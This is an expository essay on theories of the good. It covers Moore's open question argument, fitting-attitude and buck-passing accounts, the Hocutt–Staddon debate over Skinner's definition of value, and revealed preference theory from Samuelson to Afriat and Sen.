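Moore was probably wrong that Mill defined "good" as "desired", but he was right that the comparison with "visible" gives no support to step 2. If desire is evidence of what is desirable, it is like a witness's testimony, which a jury needs some reason to trust. Mill sensibly tries to choose better witnesses by restricting them to experienced people. But he had to decide that experience makes them better, and he did not learn this by observing what people desire.

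### The open question argument

Moore's open question argument is meant to show that goodness differs from any property someone might define it as. He asks the reader to take a proposed definition and ask whether the things that fit it are good. If the definition were correct, this would be like asking whether bachelors are unmarried, but it always seems to be a real question. His own example is the definition of good as what we desire to desire, which he thinks is more plausible than most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) distinguishes two forms of the argument, one about statements that the definition would make trivial and one about statements that it would make contradictory.

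If "good" meant "reinforcing", then "Reinforcers are good", a claim to which Skinner devoted much of a chapter, would be trivial, because it would mean only "Reinforcers are reinforcing". A daughter would also contradict herself if she said, "The payouts keep Dad at the slot machine, but they're no good for him." She doesn't contradict herself, so "good for him" does not mean "reinforcing for him".

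Choice involves a comparison, so the other definition works best for "better". If "better for him" means "what he chooses when he could have had the alternative", then the complaint that sleep would have been better than the late episodes is a contradiction. The definition also has an odd consequence for people who haven't chosen yet. When a woman with two job offers asks herself which job would be better for her, on this definition she is asking which one she will choose. A friend who knows her well could answer by predicting her choice, but even a correct prediction wouldn't tell her what she wanted to know.

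Moore has a separate argument about disagreement. A dying woman changes her will to leave her house to a nephew. She chooses to do this, but it reinforces nothing because she dies an hour later. An economist who defines the good by choice calls the change good, and a follower of Skinner does not. If each is only applying his own definition, they disagree no more than two people who use "bank" for different things. They could instead debate how most people use the word "good", but Moore thinks it would be absurd to tell someone to act in a certain way because most people use a certain word for such actions. Skinner wanted to persuade his readers to redesign their culture, so he needed more than a report of how people use the word.

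### Does the argument beg the question?

The philosopher William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore assumes what he has to prove. If "good" means "pleasant", then "Pleasure is good" is a tautology even if it doesn't look like one, so Moore can't simply assume that it isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore answered that it doesn't look like one. This reply is fair if we treat the appearance as evidence. Competent speakers usually notice when two expressions mean the same thing, so if almost none of them notice it here, the expressions probably differ in meaning.

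But competent speakers can fail to recognise a correct definition. In 1942 C. H. Langford raised what philosophers call the paradox of analysis. A correct analysis has the same content as the concept it analyses, so it seems it should tell us nothing new, yet some correct analyses do. A child can sort circles from ovals for years before learning that every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre. The right definition of "good" might be surprising in the same way, so the question of whether something that fits it is good might only seem open.

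W. D. Ross's work suggests a reply. Once the child understands the definition of a circle, she soon stops wondering whether a round thing might fail to satisfy it, but even people who become convinced that only pleasure is good don't come to think that "good" just means "pleasant". The same seems true of "reinforcing". Skinner had thought about reinforcement for decades and still saw a threat in the rewards that keep the slave happy.

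The argument also tests only one definition at a time, so a definition nobody has yet proposed might escape it. Moore's defenders reply that the argument becomes more persuasive with each definition that fails, especially if the failures seem to have a common cause. Many later philosophers, including R. M. Hare, thought the cause was that to call a thing good is partly to commit oneself to pursuing it, which no description of the thing can do alone. Moore did not explain the argument this way, but the explanation fits reinforcement rather well, because a drinker can sincerely predict that another whisky will strengthen his habit without being in favour of having one.

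### Water and H₂O

The most influential objection to Moore's open question argument since the 1970s is that he did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property. The objection holds even if everything he claimed about meaning is true. A person can understand both "water" and "H₂O" and still wonder whether water is H₂O, even though they are the same substance. Similarly, the open question shows at most that there are two concepts. Goodness could still be the same property as reinforcement or as being chosen, which helps Skinner's defenders.

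The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by Derek Parfit. Our concept of water is the concept of whatever stuff explains the behaviour of what we find in lakes and rivers. That leaves a gap, which chemists filled by discovering that the stuff is H₂O. Parfit sees no such gap in the concept of goodness for a scientist to fill.

Someone might answer that there is a gap, and that goodness is whatever property explains why people praise and pursue things. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in the early 1990s that this view has a strange result. Suppose reinforcement explains praise and pursuit on Earth, but conformity to ancestral custom explains them on another planet. A visitor from Earth says a painful initiation rite isn't good, and a native says it is. If "good" works like "water", each is talking about a different property and both can be right. But they seem to be disagreeing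 about the rite, and they would think so themselves.

Philosophers disagree about the open question argument. It is a strong argument that "good" means neither "reinforcing" nor "chosen". It is much weaker against someone who claims only that reinforcement or choice *makes* things good, because if that claim is informative, we should expect the question to stay open. Cases such as the happy slave and the slot machine are stronger objections to that claim.

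### Who defined the good as what ought to be desired?

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore denied that "good" has any definition, though people sometimes credit him with the view that it means "what ought to be desired". That phrase is his account of "desirable", which he then explains in terms of "good", as "what it is good to desire". When he asks what good is, he answers that "good is good, and that is the end of the matter". He thought that good, like yellow, has no parts, so we can't define it the way we define a horse, by listing its parts and how they fit together. He did think that someone might define *the* good, meaning the things that are good. If only intelligence were good, intelligence would be the good, but "good" would still be indefinable.

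At that time Moore defined the action someone ought to do as the one that will produce the most good. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1904 that this definition fails Moore's own test, because "We ought to do what produces the most good" is not a tautology. Moore accepted the objection and came to treat "ought" as a separate concept. In an unfinished preface to a second edition, he allowed that defining the good as what one ought to desire would not change the essence of his view, though he still preferred to leave it undefined.

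Henry Sidgwick, whose work influenced Moore, had already defined the good as what one ought to desire, but philosophers usually trace the view to Franz Brentano (1889) and A. C. Ewing (1940s). According to PhilPapers' *buck passing accounts of moral value*, Brentano held that a thing is good if it is correct to love it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* quotes Ewing's analysis of good as "fitting object of a pro attitude", where a pro attitude is a favourable one such as desire, admiration or love. Early defenders of this approach did not always make clear whether they were defining a word, a concept or a property, but most of the recent ones mean the property.

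T. M. Scanlon revived the approach in terms of reasons. On his account, a thing is good if it has other properties that give people reasons to respond to it favourably. If a novel is funny and well plotted, those are reasons to read it. Calling it good acknowledges that there are such reasons, but its goodness isn't an additional reason. Philosophers call this the buck-passing account because it passes the role of providing reasons from goodness to the other properties.

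These definitions explain why it would be odd to call something good but see no reason to want it. They also adapt to different kinds of value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain that a thing is valuable for its own sake if it is fitting to favour it for its own sake, and valuable as a means if it is fitting to favour it for its effects. The definitions would appeal to a critic of Skinner mainly because they don't depend on what people in fact want. A desire that is well informed, consistent and wholehearted can still have an object that doesn't deserve it.

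### The demon and the saucer of mud

Suppose a demon will torture you for a year unless you desire a saucer of mud for its own sake. You seem to have an excellent reason to desire the mud. If a thing is good whenever people have reason to desire it, the mud is good. But it's still just mud, and it isn't even useful, since your desire for it would protect you whether or not you had it.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, discuss this as the wrong kind of reasons problem. The problem also arises when people have reasons not to favour things that are valuable. If the demon threatens everyone who admires a brave nurse, they have a reason not to admire her, but she is as admirable as before.

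A milder, everyday example is a man with insomnia who might fall asleep sooner if he wanted to less, though sleep would still be good for him. Priestley found the same difficulty with reading Mill's "desirable" as "ought to be desired". Mill thinks that we ought to do something only if doing it would bring about more happiness than the alternatives, so he must think that we ought to desire a thing only if *desiring* it would. But wanting sleep and sleeping have different effects, and for Mill only the effects of sleeping make sleep desirable.

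Some philosophers deny that the threat gives you any reason to desire the mud. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem*, they think it gives you at most a reason to *try* to desire it, and that people confuse the two reasons. Similarly, they say that in Blaise Pascal's wager, the hope of heaven may be a reason to get yourself to believe in God, but it is not a reason to believe that God exists, because it is not evidence that he does.

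This reply is somewhat plausible. You can come to want soup by thinking about how it will taste, but you can't come to want mud by thinking about the threat of torture. You would probably need hypnosis or a pill. However, the reply implies that the threat gives you a reason to take every step you could towards the desire but no reason to have it, so anyone who finds that hard to believe will want a different solution.

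Counting only reasons that come from the thing itself doesn't exclude the demon's threat, because one of the mud's properties is that the demon will torture you unless you desire it. We could exclude this property on the ground that it doesn't make the mud valuable, but then we would be using the idea of value to explain what value is. According to *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, the problem is that some reasons for favourable attitudes come from properties that don't make their objects valuable, and defenders of the theory have to identify those reasons.

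McHugh and Way (2016), in *Fittingness First*, propose that the trouble comes from explaining fittingness by reasons, so that an attitude is fitting when there is sufficient reason for it. They instead take fittingness as basic and explain reasons in terms of it. Fear is a fitting response to a charging bull but not to a sleeping kitten, and nobody can change this by offering you money to fear the kitten. Similarly, the demon can make it disastrous for you not to want the mud, but he can't make the mud fitting to want. This seems to be the best of the replies, and it brings the theory back from Scanlon's version to something close to Ewing's. Its drawback is that nobody can explain what fittingness consists in, because the theory takes it as basic.

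### One evaluative term for another

Moore's defenders may feel that this definition concedes too much. Moore said that good is indefinable, and his critics have explained it by another evaluative term that is itself indefinable, so a person who wanted to know what goodness is may be no wiser.

On its face, the definition isn't circular, since it uses the words "fitting" and "desire" but not "good". It would become circular if we had to explain why a desire is fitting by saying that its object is good. Mooreans accept that explanation and would say that people ought to want a famine to end because the famine is bad. Scanlon would say the reason is that children are starving, and that "because it is bad" adds nothing. Both explanations sound natural, and the dispute continues. Francesco Orsi and Andrés Garcia published an explanation-based objection to the definition in 2020, and Rabinowicz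 and Rønnow-Rasmussen responded in *Explaining value* (2021).

Philosophers also disagree about whether "fitting" is an evaluative term. Howard (2023), in *Notes to Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, cites Selim Berker's argument that fittingness belongs in a family of its own, separate from "good" and "bad" and from "ought" and "must". If Berker is right, the charge needs rewording but loses little force, because a psychologist who finds "good" mysterious will find "fitting" no clearer.

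We can also apply Moore's test to these definitions. "There is reason to desire it, but is it good?" is an open question, as the demon example shows. "It is fitting to desire it for its own sake, but is it good?" sounds much closer to a closed one. Defenders can take this as a sign that they have found the right analysis. A sceptic will suspect that they adjusted their idea of fittingness until it matched their idea of goodness, which would close the question without explaining much.

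Ewing's definition still simplifies the theory. After Moore accepted Russell's criticism, he had two basic ideas, "good" and "ought", and had to accept as a further fact that people ought to respond favourably to good things. Ewing needs only one basic idea, and that fact follows from his definition.

Ewing's definition is less helpful to someone who wants to know which desires are mistaken. Two people who accept it can still disagree about whether Rawls's grass counter has a fitting aim, even if they agree about every fact of her life, including how often she counts and what she would give up to keep counting.

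## Hocutt and Staddon: is there a test for what is worthy of desire?

A critic who says that counting grass is not worth desiring needs some way to show it. Max Hocutt, a retired University of Alabama philosopher, thinks there is no objective way to do so, and he uses this to defend Skinner's theory of value. According to the programme for his 2012 talk *A Behavioral Analysis of Morality and Value*, Hocutt is one of only two philosophers Skinner mentions in his autobiography. Hocutt's opponent was John Staddon, a Duke University psychologist who trained in Harvard's pigeon laboratory and admires Skinner's experiments much more than his philosophy.

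### The exchange

In *Behaviorism* (enlarged in 1999), Staddon objects that equating the good with positive reinforcement gives people no independent guide to what is good. The definition doesn't identify which things are reinforcing, and nobody can list in advance everything that might reinforce a pigeon's behaviour, let alone a person's. Staddon also thinks Skinner confuses what people pursue with what they should pursue.

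Staddon calls Skinner's further standard, the survival of the culture, a "Nostradamus" criterion because nobody can foresee which customs will help a culture to survive. He finds it about as helpful as telling a young investor to buy low and sell high. Smoking, for example, mostly kills people after their most productive years, so a society that encouraged it might outlast one that had to support more old people. Staddon calls this suggestion callous and improbable, but he doesn't think anyone can dismiss it out of hand.

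Staddon makes similar criticisms of the biologist E. O. Wilson, who wrote in 1998 that "ought" is shorthand for a factual statement about what a society chose or was coerced to do and then codified. If Wilson is right, no society can codify something it ought not to do.

Staddon made these charges in a 2004 essay in *Behavior and Philosophy*, which Hocutt once edited. In *Naturalist Moral Theory* (2009), Hocutt replied that the supposed fallacies were valuable contributions to understanding how people make and discuss ethical choices. He defended a version of Skinner's definition, in which the good is whatever can reinforce desire for it. Skinner usually spoke of reinforcing behaviour, so Hocutt's version gives desire a larger role than Skinner might have liked.

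Staddon answered in *Faith and Goodness* (2009). Both men credit the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume with the point that nobody can derive what ought to be done from what is the case. Staddon complains that Hocutt still derives "ought" from observing what people care about, which amounts to saying "you should do what you want to do".

This summary is a little unfair. Suppose a father wants to miss his daughter's school play to watch a football match. If the match would bore him and the play would leave him eager to see her next one, then the play is good for him on Hocutt's definition, even though he wants to watch the match. His family also cares whether he comes, and this counts too because Hocutt's phrase was "what *we* care about". Staddon's complaint is more convincing when a person's desires persist after experience and everyone around him shares them, because Hocutt's theory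 then gives no grounds for criticising them.

Hocutt replied in the same issue of the journal, and both men returned to the subject in *The Behavior Analyst* in 2013. Staddon's paper, *Faith, Fact, and Behaviorism*, argues from the history of eugenics. Many eminent scientists, judges and politicians once wanted to improve the human race by controlling who had children, and North Carolina's Eugenics Board oversaw compulsory sterilisations until 1977. Staddon accepts their scientific premise that selective breeding works on people as it does on dogs. He considers their other premise, that the race needed improving and they knew how to improve it, a matter of faith. Skinner, writing about culture, had dismissed "quibbling about the word improve" as useless. Staddon points out that a eugenicist could have used the same reply to dismiss questions about what it means to improve the race.

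### Staddon's earlier use of Moore

In 1980 Staddon was more sympathetic to behavioural definitions of value. In his chapter *Optimality Analyses of Operant Behavior and Their Relation to Optimal Foraging*, he praised the economists' idea of revealed preference, which defines the better of two states as the one someone chooses. He called this an "admirably behavioristic view of utility" and compared it with Darwinian fitness. Biologists count an organism as fitter if it leaves more descendants, even if it is repulsive in every other way.

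Staddon cited Moore in support. In the preface to *Principia Ethica*, Moore says that many things are good in themselves, and that goodness is the only property that all good things share and nothing else has. Staddon took this to mean that the good has no intrinsic qualities. He acknowledged that Moore believed in one set of good things for everybody, but he thought we could now let each person have their own set.

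This reading is mostly wrong. Moore thought that good things share a property, goodness, and that no other property marks them out. If people always chose the better thing, being chosen would be such a property, so Moore's sentence counts against revealed preference. Staddon is right only that neither view involves looking for an ingredient common to food, music and friendship. His textbook chapter *Reward and Punishment* attributes to Moore the conclusion that nothing beyond an animal's reaction marks a situation as good or bad. But Moore argued that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either, and in that case there would be no reactions for goodness to consist in.

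By 1999 Staddon was citing Moore against Skinner, for the claim that observing people's behaviour will never yield a rule that picks out exactly the things they call good. This is compatible with the 1980 chapter if the chapter was only about predicting behaviour. A psychologist can define "better" by choice to predict what a pigeon will peck, and still deny that the definition tells anyone how to live.

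But the 1980 chapter also claims that if the pursuit of pleasure guides our behaviour, it makes no difference whether it ought to, since nobody debates the moral virtues of a natural law. This is hard to reconcile with Staddon's later insistence on separating "is" from "ought". It is also unconvincing, because people who can't help pursuing pleasure might still pursue it by torturing prisoners or by playing the oboe, and we can ask which they ought to do.

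### Hocutt's argument from the lack of a test

In his reply to *Faith and Goodness*, Hocutt took up the objection that he had overlooked the fact that people sometimes desire the wrong things. He understood Staddon to agree with Moore that the good is what is worthy of desire. (This is really Moore's account of "desirable".) Hocutt's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People call some desires wrong.
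2. By this, Moore and Staddon mean that the object of the desire is not worthy of desire.
3. There is no objective test of worthiness.
4. So "people ought to desire this" can mean only that the speaker, and people like the speaker, desire others to desire it.

Hocutt concludes that we cannot talk about values without talking about desires.

When people call a desire wrong, they don't always mean that its object is unworthy. Many ordinary criticisms of desire are about faults we can test for, such as the hiker's false belief about the stream or the reversal in one man's ranking of two lotteries, and the argument doesn't affect these. It counts only against criticisms that remain when the person is informed, consistent and content, as Rawls's grass counter is.

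For these cases, Staddon more or less concedes that there is no test. In his 2013 paper he retells a story about a nineteenth-century Indian Mughal who received a microscope as a gift, was appalled by what it revealed and got rid of it. We think the Mughal was wrong not to value science, but Staddon says this is "a matter of our faith versus theirs". Other philosophers would reply that people test judgements of worth by checking them for consistency, imagining new cases and listening to those who have tried both alternatives. These methods do change minds, but they don't guarantee that two careful people will agree, so Hocutt is right that we have nothing like litmus paper for worthiness.

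Even if there is no test for what is worthy of desire, it doesn't follow that there are no facts about it, as two of Staddon's own examples show. He answers the question of whether Jesus once turned water into wine with "Don't know, can't know", but either Jesus did or he didn't. Staddon also appeals to the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. Many mathematicians believe that those statements are still true or false. The comparison with ethics is loose, because mathematicians can sometimes settle such a statement by adopting stronger axioms that most of them accept.

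The lack of a test also doesn't tell us what a word means. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers active from the 1920s, held that a sentence has no factual meaning unless it is true by logic or some observation could bear on it. If they were right and no observation bears on worthiness, "This is worthy of desire" would state no fact at all, not even one about the speaker's desires. There is no reliable test for ghosts, but "This house is haunted" doesn't mean "I am afraid of this house", even if everyone who says it is afraid.

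Hocutt could argue separately that his translation best explains how people use the word "ought". It explains some uses well, since adults who say that children ought to want to learn usually want them to want to learn. But a tobacco executive and his colleagues want other people to desire cigarettes, yet he can consistently say that nobody ought to desire them. A woman who loves an empty beach may think it is worth desiring, yet hope that nobody else desires it.

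Hocutt might reply that only some desires about other people's desires count, and exclude those based on profit or a dislike of crowds. This deals with both cases. But he would have to explain why the remaining desires are the relevant ones without saying that people have them because they think the thing is worth desiring.

### Can two communities disagree?

Suppose a supporter of eugenics said in 1925 that people ought to want the state to sterilise the "unfit", and a critic today says that they ought not to want this. On Hocutt's translation, each speaker reports what they and people like them want others to want. Both reports are true, yet the critic surely means to deny what the eugenicist said.

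Hocutt can answer that the conflict is between their desires. If one person wants the window open and another wants it closed, they can argue without either saying anything false. Philosophers call this disagreement in attitude, and it explains why moral arguments matter to people and why they get heated.

Hocutt's account explains less well how people change their minds. Imagine that a former member of the Eugenics Board says, "We were wrong, even though all of us agreed." Suppose he has learned no new facts about the people whose sterilisation he approved. On Hocutt's account, his earlier claims about what people ought to want were true when he made them, and his desires have since changed. He thinks he made a mistake, but under Hocutt's translation there is nothing he was mistaken about.

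Wilson's account has even more trouble here. North Carolina had codified compulsory sterilisation, so if "ought" denotes what a society has chosen and codified, the Board was doing what it ought to do, and a critic who said otherwise in 1950 would have been wrong about what the word means.

### How much error does "potential to reinforce" allow?

Hocutt's definition of the good is better than his account of "ought" for identifying mistakes. By that definition, a father who chooses a boring match over the play is wrong about what would sustain his desire, and a man who has never tried oysters may fail to desire something that would be good for him. Revealed preference can't be used to identify either mistake from a single choice, because it counts whatever the father picks as better for him at the time.

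But many bad things also strengthen the desire for them. A slot machine makes a gambler want to keep playing, so it has the potential that Hocutt requires. Other things are good partly because they end a desire. A woman with appendicitis wants an operation, has it, and never wants another. Hocutt could plausibly say that the operation would reinforce her desire for medical help if she fell ill again. But if she dies of something else in her sleep a week later, the operation was still good, and it seems odd that its goodness should depend on what she would have wanted in an illness that never came.

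The word "potential" also needs limits. Staddon observes that social fashion keeps creating reinforcers. British drivers, for example, pay thousands of pounds for number plates that look unremarkable to everyone else, and one seller was asking £24,000 for "36KC". Given the right upbringing, almost anything might reinforce someone's desire for it. If "potential" covers every possible upbringing, almost everything is good. If it covers only normal, healthy or well-informed people, Hocutt has to justify choosing those conditions, and he can't do that by observing what reinforces desires under each set of conditions.

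### Does Hocutt's definition pass his own test?

We can often find out whether something reinforces a person's desire for it by giving it to them and seeing whether they want more. This gives Hocutt an advantage over Moore, who offers no comparable procedure for detecting goodness. But the experiment doesn't test whether what reinforces desire is good. So if we apply Hocutt's standard for worthiness to his own definition, it might mean only that he and people like him want the rest of us to value reinforcers.

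He can avoid this by treating the definition as a claim about how people use the word "good", which we can test by asking them. He then has to account for speakers who say that the slot machine keeps Dad playing but is no good for him. Or he can treat the definition as a proposal to use the word in a new way. He wouldn't need to test a proposal, but he couldn't use it to refute someone who uses "good" in the old way and says that people sometimes desire the wrong things.

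### Faith as an alternative

Staddon instead admits that our values rest on faith, by which he means belief that science cannot prove. In 2013 he argued that science itself depends on such beliefs, including the beliefs that nature obeys fixed laws and that honesty and science are valuable. Without some notion of good and bad, no one would ever act on facts.

But Hume thought that passions, which are not beliefs, supply the motive. A thirsty woman reaches for a glass because she wants a drink and believes that the glass contains water. She doesn't need an unprovable belief about the value of drinking. If the only problem is that facts alone don't move people, Hocutt can solve it by appealing to desires. Staddon instead needs faith to determine which of our desires are the right ones.

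Staddon's appeal to faith does allow for disagreement in a way that Hocutt's account does not. If a eugenicist believes that the state should sterilise people and his critic believes that it should not, they contradict each other, and a person who changes sides can say that his old belief was false. But Staddon can't say how to find out which belief is false. He writes that there is no rational or scientific answer to why American opinion now opposes eugenic measures, which leaves him with little to say to anyone who wants to bring them back.

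In a published exchange with Staddon, the philosopher Douglas Groothuis objects that principles without a source are arbitrary, and recommends God as the source. Staddon replies that his own source is "just a faith in the value of science". The eugenicists had that faith too, so it can't be the basis for condemning them. In 2013, Staddon's advice is to listen to arguments, examine your beliefs, "but then believe!" This is sensible, but listening to arguments about values is pointless unless some of them are better than others, and Staddon doesn't explain what makes them better.

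### What we desire to desire

Hocutt explains "ought" by what people want *others* to desire. Bertrand Russell had explained "good" by what people want *themselves* to desire, in a paper he read in 1897 to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society. He contrasted desires we want to have with desires we dislike having. The reluctant smoker dislikes his craving, so under Russell's theory it can count as a mistake. The theory also makes the study of what is good a branch of psychology, as Russell saw.

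In *Desiring to Desire*, Pigden identifies Russell as the unnamed target of section 13 of *Principia Ethica*, where Moore discusses the definition. Moore asks us to consider whether it is good to desire to desire something, A. If Russell's definition were correct, we would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A. Moore thinks we obviously have nothing so complicated in mind.

David Lewis revived the theory in 1989. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to desire to desire it. The ideal conditions matter because second-order desires can be the mistaken ones. Suppose a woman who grew up in a sect that forbade dancing loves to dance but wishes she didn't. On Russell's version, her wish counts against dancing, while Lewis can say that she might lose the wish if she could vividly imagine life without the sect's teaching. If she would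 keep it even then, it counts against dancing on Lewis's theory too.

Pigden finds two arguments in Moore. The first, like the charge of tautology against Mill, is that a definition of "good" can't also be a reason for action. Skinner faces this problem if he recommends a world full of positive reinforcers because they are good by definition. Russell and Lewis avoid it because they wanted to explain why people who think a thing good usually have some motive to pursue it. Hocutt can avoid it in the same way if he is only explaining ethical language.

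The second is the open question argument. Pigden thinks Moore's version fails, partly because of the paradox of analysis, and he proposes a weaker one. On this version, if some competent speakers can conceive of a thing that fits a definition without being good, that is evidence against the definition, but not proof. We would also have to test each definition separately.

Pigden objects to Lewis by citing Martin Luther, who would have found it ridiculous to take the desires of sinful human beings as a guide to the good. Lewis asks what bad thing ideal people would desire to desire, or what good thing they would not. Pigden answers with an example from science fiction, in which humans spread through the galaxy and ruin every planet they reach, so that their extinction would be good from the point of view of the universe. Even ideal humans would surely not desire to desire their own extinction.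 Pigden claims only that someone who calls our extinction good isn't contradicting himself.

The example counts against a definition of good in general, but it has little bearing on what is good for a particular person. Lewis could also reply that we have not imagined ideal people until we imagine them as less attached to their own species. Pigden's method also applies to Hocutt. When the tobacco executive says that nobody ought to desire the cigarettes he wants them to desire, he seems to know what "ought" means.

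## The consistent shopper: preference defined by choice within a budget

Russell and Hocutt explain value by desires, which an observer can't see. Economists couldn't observe utility either, and in 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to drop it and base the theory of consumer behaviour on what people buy. By then most theorists had stopped claiming to measure how much satisfaction a shopper gets, but Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Theorists still made assumptions about the shopper's state of mind, for example that the more beans she has, the less rice she will give up for another kilo of them. Samuelson asked why anyone should believe this, except that it leads to plausible predictions about demand.

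Samuelson wanted to replace such assumptions with restrictions on purchases, which anyone can check against purchase records. Ten years later he wrote that a shopper, whom he called a "guinea-pig", reveals his preferences by his market behaviour, if he has consistent preferences.

### Two weeks of rice and beans

A bundle that someone buys is *revealed preferred* to any other bundle she could have bought for the same money or less. If the other bundle would have cost less, the one she bought is *strictly* revealed preferred to it. If she buys bundle *x* at prices *p*, then *x* is revealed preferred to *y* when *p·x* ≥ *p·y*, where *p·x* is the cost of *x* at those prices. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference is that if someone buys one bundle when she could afford a second, she never buys the second when she could afford the first.

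Suppose a shopper buys only rice and beans, by the kilo, and write (1, 2) for one kilo of rice and two of beans. The two bundles cost:

| Price of rice and of beans | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| £1 and £2 | £5 | £4 |
| £2 and £1 | £4 | £5 |

In the first week rice costs £1 and beans £2, and she buys (1, 2) for £5. She could have had (2, 1) for £4, so (1, 2) is strictly revealed preferred to (2, 1). In the second week the prices are swapped. She buys (2, 1) for £5 when (1, 2) would have cost £4, so (2, 1) is strictly revealed preferred to (1, 2). Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, so no single ranking fits both purchases.

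This conclusion depends on assuming that she always prefers more food. In the first week she could have bought (2, 1) and spent the remaining pound on a third kilo of rice, so if she likes having more, she must prefer (1, 2) to (2, 1). Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without some such assumption, any purchases fit a shopper who is indifferent between everything.

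Her choices may be inconsistent because she had guests in the second week who don't eat beans, or because she takes a high price as a sign of quality. Violating the axiom shows that she was not following one fixed ranking of bundles, but not that she made a mistake.

If the purchases are swapped, she buys more of whichever food is cheaper, and the inconsistency disappears. When rice costs £1 and beans £2, she buys (2, 1) for £4, and (1, 2) would have cost £5. When the prices are reversed, she buys (1, 2) for £4, and (2, 1) would have cost £5. Each time, the other bundle would have cost more than she spent, so neither is revealed preferred to the other.

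### Longer cycles and Afriat's theorem

A shopper can satisfy the weak axiom and still go round in a circle. Suppose she has £2 to spend each week and can also buy oats:

- Rice costs £2 a kilo, beans £1 and oats £3. She buys a kilo of rice.
- Beans cost £2 a kilo, oats £1 and rice £3. She buys a kilo of beans.
- Oats cost £2 a kilo, rice £1 and beans £3. She buys a kilo of oats.

No two of these purchases conflict. For example, she bought rice when she could have bought beans, but she couldn't afford a kilo of rice when she bought beans. Together, though, the purchases imply that she prefers rice to beans, beans to oats, and oats to rice. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles. A shopper satisfies it if no chain of purchases, however long, has each bundle revealed preferred to the next and the last strictly revealed preferred to the first.

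Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with the amount of food will satisfy GARP, since otherwise the first bundle in the cycle would have a higher utility than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is much more surprising. If a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, then there is a utility function that gives each bundle the shopper bought at least as high a utility as any other she could have afforded at the time. Dziewulski and colleagues stress that GARP is therefore the only consequence of this kind of utility maximisation. A computer can easily check whether a record satisfies GARP by solving a set of linear inequalities.

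For the shopper who buys whatever is cheap, one suitable function is the number of kilos of rice multiplied by the number of kilos of beans. Both of her bundles have a utility of 2, the highest she could get for £4 at either set of prices. Spending all £4 on rice, for example, would have given her a utility of 0.

But this function isn't the only one that fits. Write *r* for kilos of rice and *b* for kilos of beans, and let her utility be the smaller of *r* + 2*b* − 3 and 2*r* + *b* − 4. Both purchases still maximise it, but (2, 1) has a utility of 1 and (1, 2) a utility of 0. If we instead subtract 4 from the first expression and 3 from the second, both purchases still maximise utility, but the ranking reverses. So her purchases are consistent, but they don't show which of the two bundles she prefers.

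Samuelson set out to eliminate utility, but the research he began provided ways to construct it. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) describes the turning point as Hendrik Houthakker's 1950 proof that a stronger axiom about choices has exactly the same implications for demand as the older theory of preferences. Economists could therefore keep using utility functions while claiming only to describe consistent choices.

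### What a consistent chooser can get wrong

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine that we could measure a man's happiness perfectly, and that he always chooses whatever makes him least happy. He might do this because of a mental illness or a bad rule of thumb. His choices are consistent, so he maximises a utility function, but that function ranks his options in the reverse order of how happy they make him. Rubinstein and Salant think it would be absurd to use it as an indicator of his well-being.

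More ordinary errors can also be consistent. A man with diabetes may buy a useless herbal tea instead of insulin, and buy more of it when the price falls. A drinker who is ruining his liver may respond to the price of whisky exactly as the theory predicts. A man may likewise attend more dogfights when tickets are cheaper. GARP can't detect the ignorance, self-destruction or cruelty in these choices, and it was never meant to.

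GARP detects only one of the five faults that people may have in mind when they call a desire wrong, which is conflict with the person's other choices. A critic who says that people sometimes desire the wrong things usually means a different fault.

### Sen on commitment

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that even consistent choices may not reveal preferences. One of his arguments uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each will get a shorter sentence if he confesses, whatever the other does, but both will serve less time if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose each man cares only about his own sentence, but both stay silent because they were brought up never to inform on anyone. An observer who infers their preferences from their choices will wrongly conclude that each man wants to spare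 the other. They are following a rule, and it gets both of them out sooner than if both had confessed.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If you try to stop someone from being tortured because knowing about it upsets you, you are acting from sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose an option they believe is worse for them than another they could have chosen.

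Suppose two women each pay an extra pound for eggs from hens that live outdoors. One couldn't have enjoyed her breakfast otherwise. The other wouldn't have thought about the hens again either way, but she believes that nobody should keep hens in cages. Their receipts are identical, but the first woman got a breakfast she could enjoy for her extra pound, while the second is a pound worse off and knew that she would be.

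Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that self-interest is the only motive that matters in economic life. Nuno Martins explains in a discussion of Sen's work that this assumption removes the need to disentangle people's motives, because it rules out all the others. Sen thought economists expected far too much of one preference ordering when they used it to represent a person's interests, his welfare, his opinion about what should be done and his actual choices. He concludes that anyone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

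A revealed-preference theorist could accept all of this. The second woman does prefer the more expensive eggs, in the sense that she chooses them, and the economist can predict what she will do when the price goes up. On this view, Sen's examples are an objection only to using her preference to measure how well off she is.

### The last apple

Sen's later objection is also about consistency. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that older theories took preference as basic and judged choices consistent if they maximised it. Revealed-preference theory takes choice as basic, so consistency has to be a property of the choices themselves, whatever motivated them.

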